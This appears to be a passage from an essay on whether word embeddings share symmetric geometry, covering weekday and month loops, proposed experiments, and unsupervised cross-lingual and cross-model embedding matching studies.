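The best evidence is therefore what the theory predicted before anyone had looked. Examples are the Lissajous curves of Karkada and colleagues and the higher harmonics in the star activations, since the researchers who discovered the sphere had fitted only the three coordinates of position. Both predictions concern finer details of families already known to have a regular shape. Nobody appears to have chosen a new family, fixed its group and corpus in advance, and then looked for the predicted shape.

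### Would any smooth loop do as well?

With the large weekend effect, the days still form a loop in the right order but keep little of the symmetry, as we would expect from the account based on distance alone. The chord embeddings trained on Beethoven's music in its original keys are a real example of such a loop.

The group adds equal steps and paired eigenvalues. It also applies to kernels that don't fall with distance, which offer the best chance of distinguishing the two accounts.

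Compass words in trail guides are a promising test case. If "north" is more strongly associated with "south" than with "east", association doesn't fall steadily with distance around the ring, so only the symmetry account still predicts equal eigenvalues for the two axes. Researchers would have to choose the guides before computing the table.

Another test would be to duplicate passages in a corpus that mention Saturday and Sunday together, retrain the embeddings and measure the split in the leading pair. The symmetry account, with the perturbation calculation above, predicts the size of the split and which axis grows, whereas the loop account predicts only that the days stay in order.

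The most useful study might be one that picks fifty word families and a group for each, publishes the list, and then reports every R² along with the scores of random relabellings. It would also give the first real estimate of how common the symmetry is.

### Matching whole vocabularies without a dictionary

Until someone does that, we have only indirect evidence about the vocabulary as a whole. It comes from methods that match two sets of embeddings by their shape alone, as the colour-matching experiments did for 93 colours.

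Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, trained 300-dimensional word embeddings separately on each language's Wikipedia. They then looked for a single rotation, W, that would map one language's embeddings onto another's without using a dictionary. They trained a network to tell the rotated embeddings from the target language's own, and adjusted W to make this as hard as possible. Finally, they paired frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, and used these pairs as a provisional dictionary to refine W.

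The test used 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 possible translations for each word. From Spanish to English, the first choice was correct 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a rotation fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 words.

As with the colours, an exact symmetry would make wrong matches tie with the right one, so the method could reach 83% only by luck. Its success suggests that no exact symmetry moves a large part of the English vocabulary.

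The failure of a simpler version of the method supports this reading. Conneau and colleagues tried matching only the averages of the two sets and their spread in each direction, and this didn't work. Spread is the same in a direction and its opposite, so a description based on spread alone is symmetric under flips of every axis, much like the flips of gender and royalty. The correct match must therefore depend on finer, asymmetric details of the shape.

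Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea from words to passages of text and from languages to models. They trained a translator between the embeddings of two models, using a million passages for each model, with none in common. Between five text-only models, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases. The translator can bend the space as well as rotate it, but its training penalises changes to inner products, so an exact symmetry would create the same ties.

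Together, these results suggest that exact symmetry holds only within small families of words, but this is an inference, since neither study set out to test for symmetry. The months are consistent with it. The shifts approximately preserve the twelve-by-twelve block of M*, but not the months' associations with the rest of the vocabulary, because "ski" goes with January and not with July. The method can use those outside words to identify which Spanish month is January, even if it can't do so from the ring alone.

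The most serious limit on this inference is that these methods need only a small asymmetry that both sets share, while the explanation from symmetry needs only approximate invariance. A vocabulary could be nearly symmetric under some large group and still contain enough irregular detail for the methods to find the right match. Jha and colleagues found that accuracy in one pairing fell from 92% to 1% when they had only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, but was 81% with 50,000. That would fit a method that relies on fine detail, although a shortage of data could hurt accuracy for many other reasons.

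They also kept only the best of several training runs, because training was unstable. If a symmetry group had only two elements, about half the runs might reach the correct match, and keeping the best run could hide the ones that didn't. Swapping every singular noun with its plural might plausibly be such a symmetry, at least approximately.

Failures don't show that a vocabulary is symmetric, either. Conneau and colleagues got only 32.5% right from English to Chinese, probably because the two vocabularies have different shapes. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, estimated how closely pairs of embedding spaces match and found weaker matches between more distantly related languages. *IsoVec* (2022) describes the same problem for texts on different subjects, and *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual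 Dictionary Induction* (2018) reports that success also depends heavily on the embedding algorithm's settings. As with the colour-blind raters, checking how well the wrong matches fit would help to distinguish symmetry from a difference in shape.
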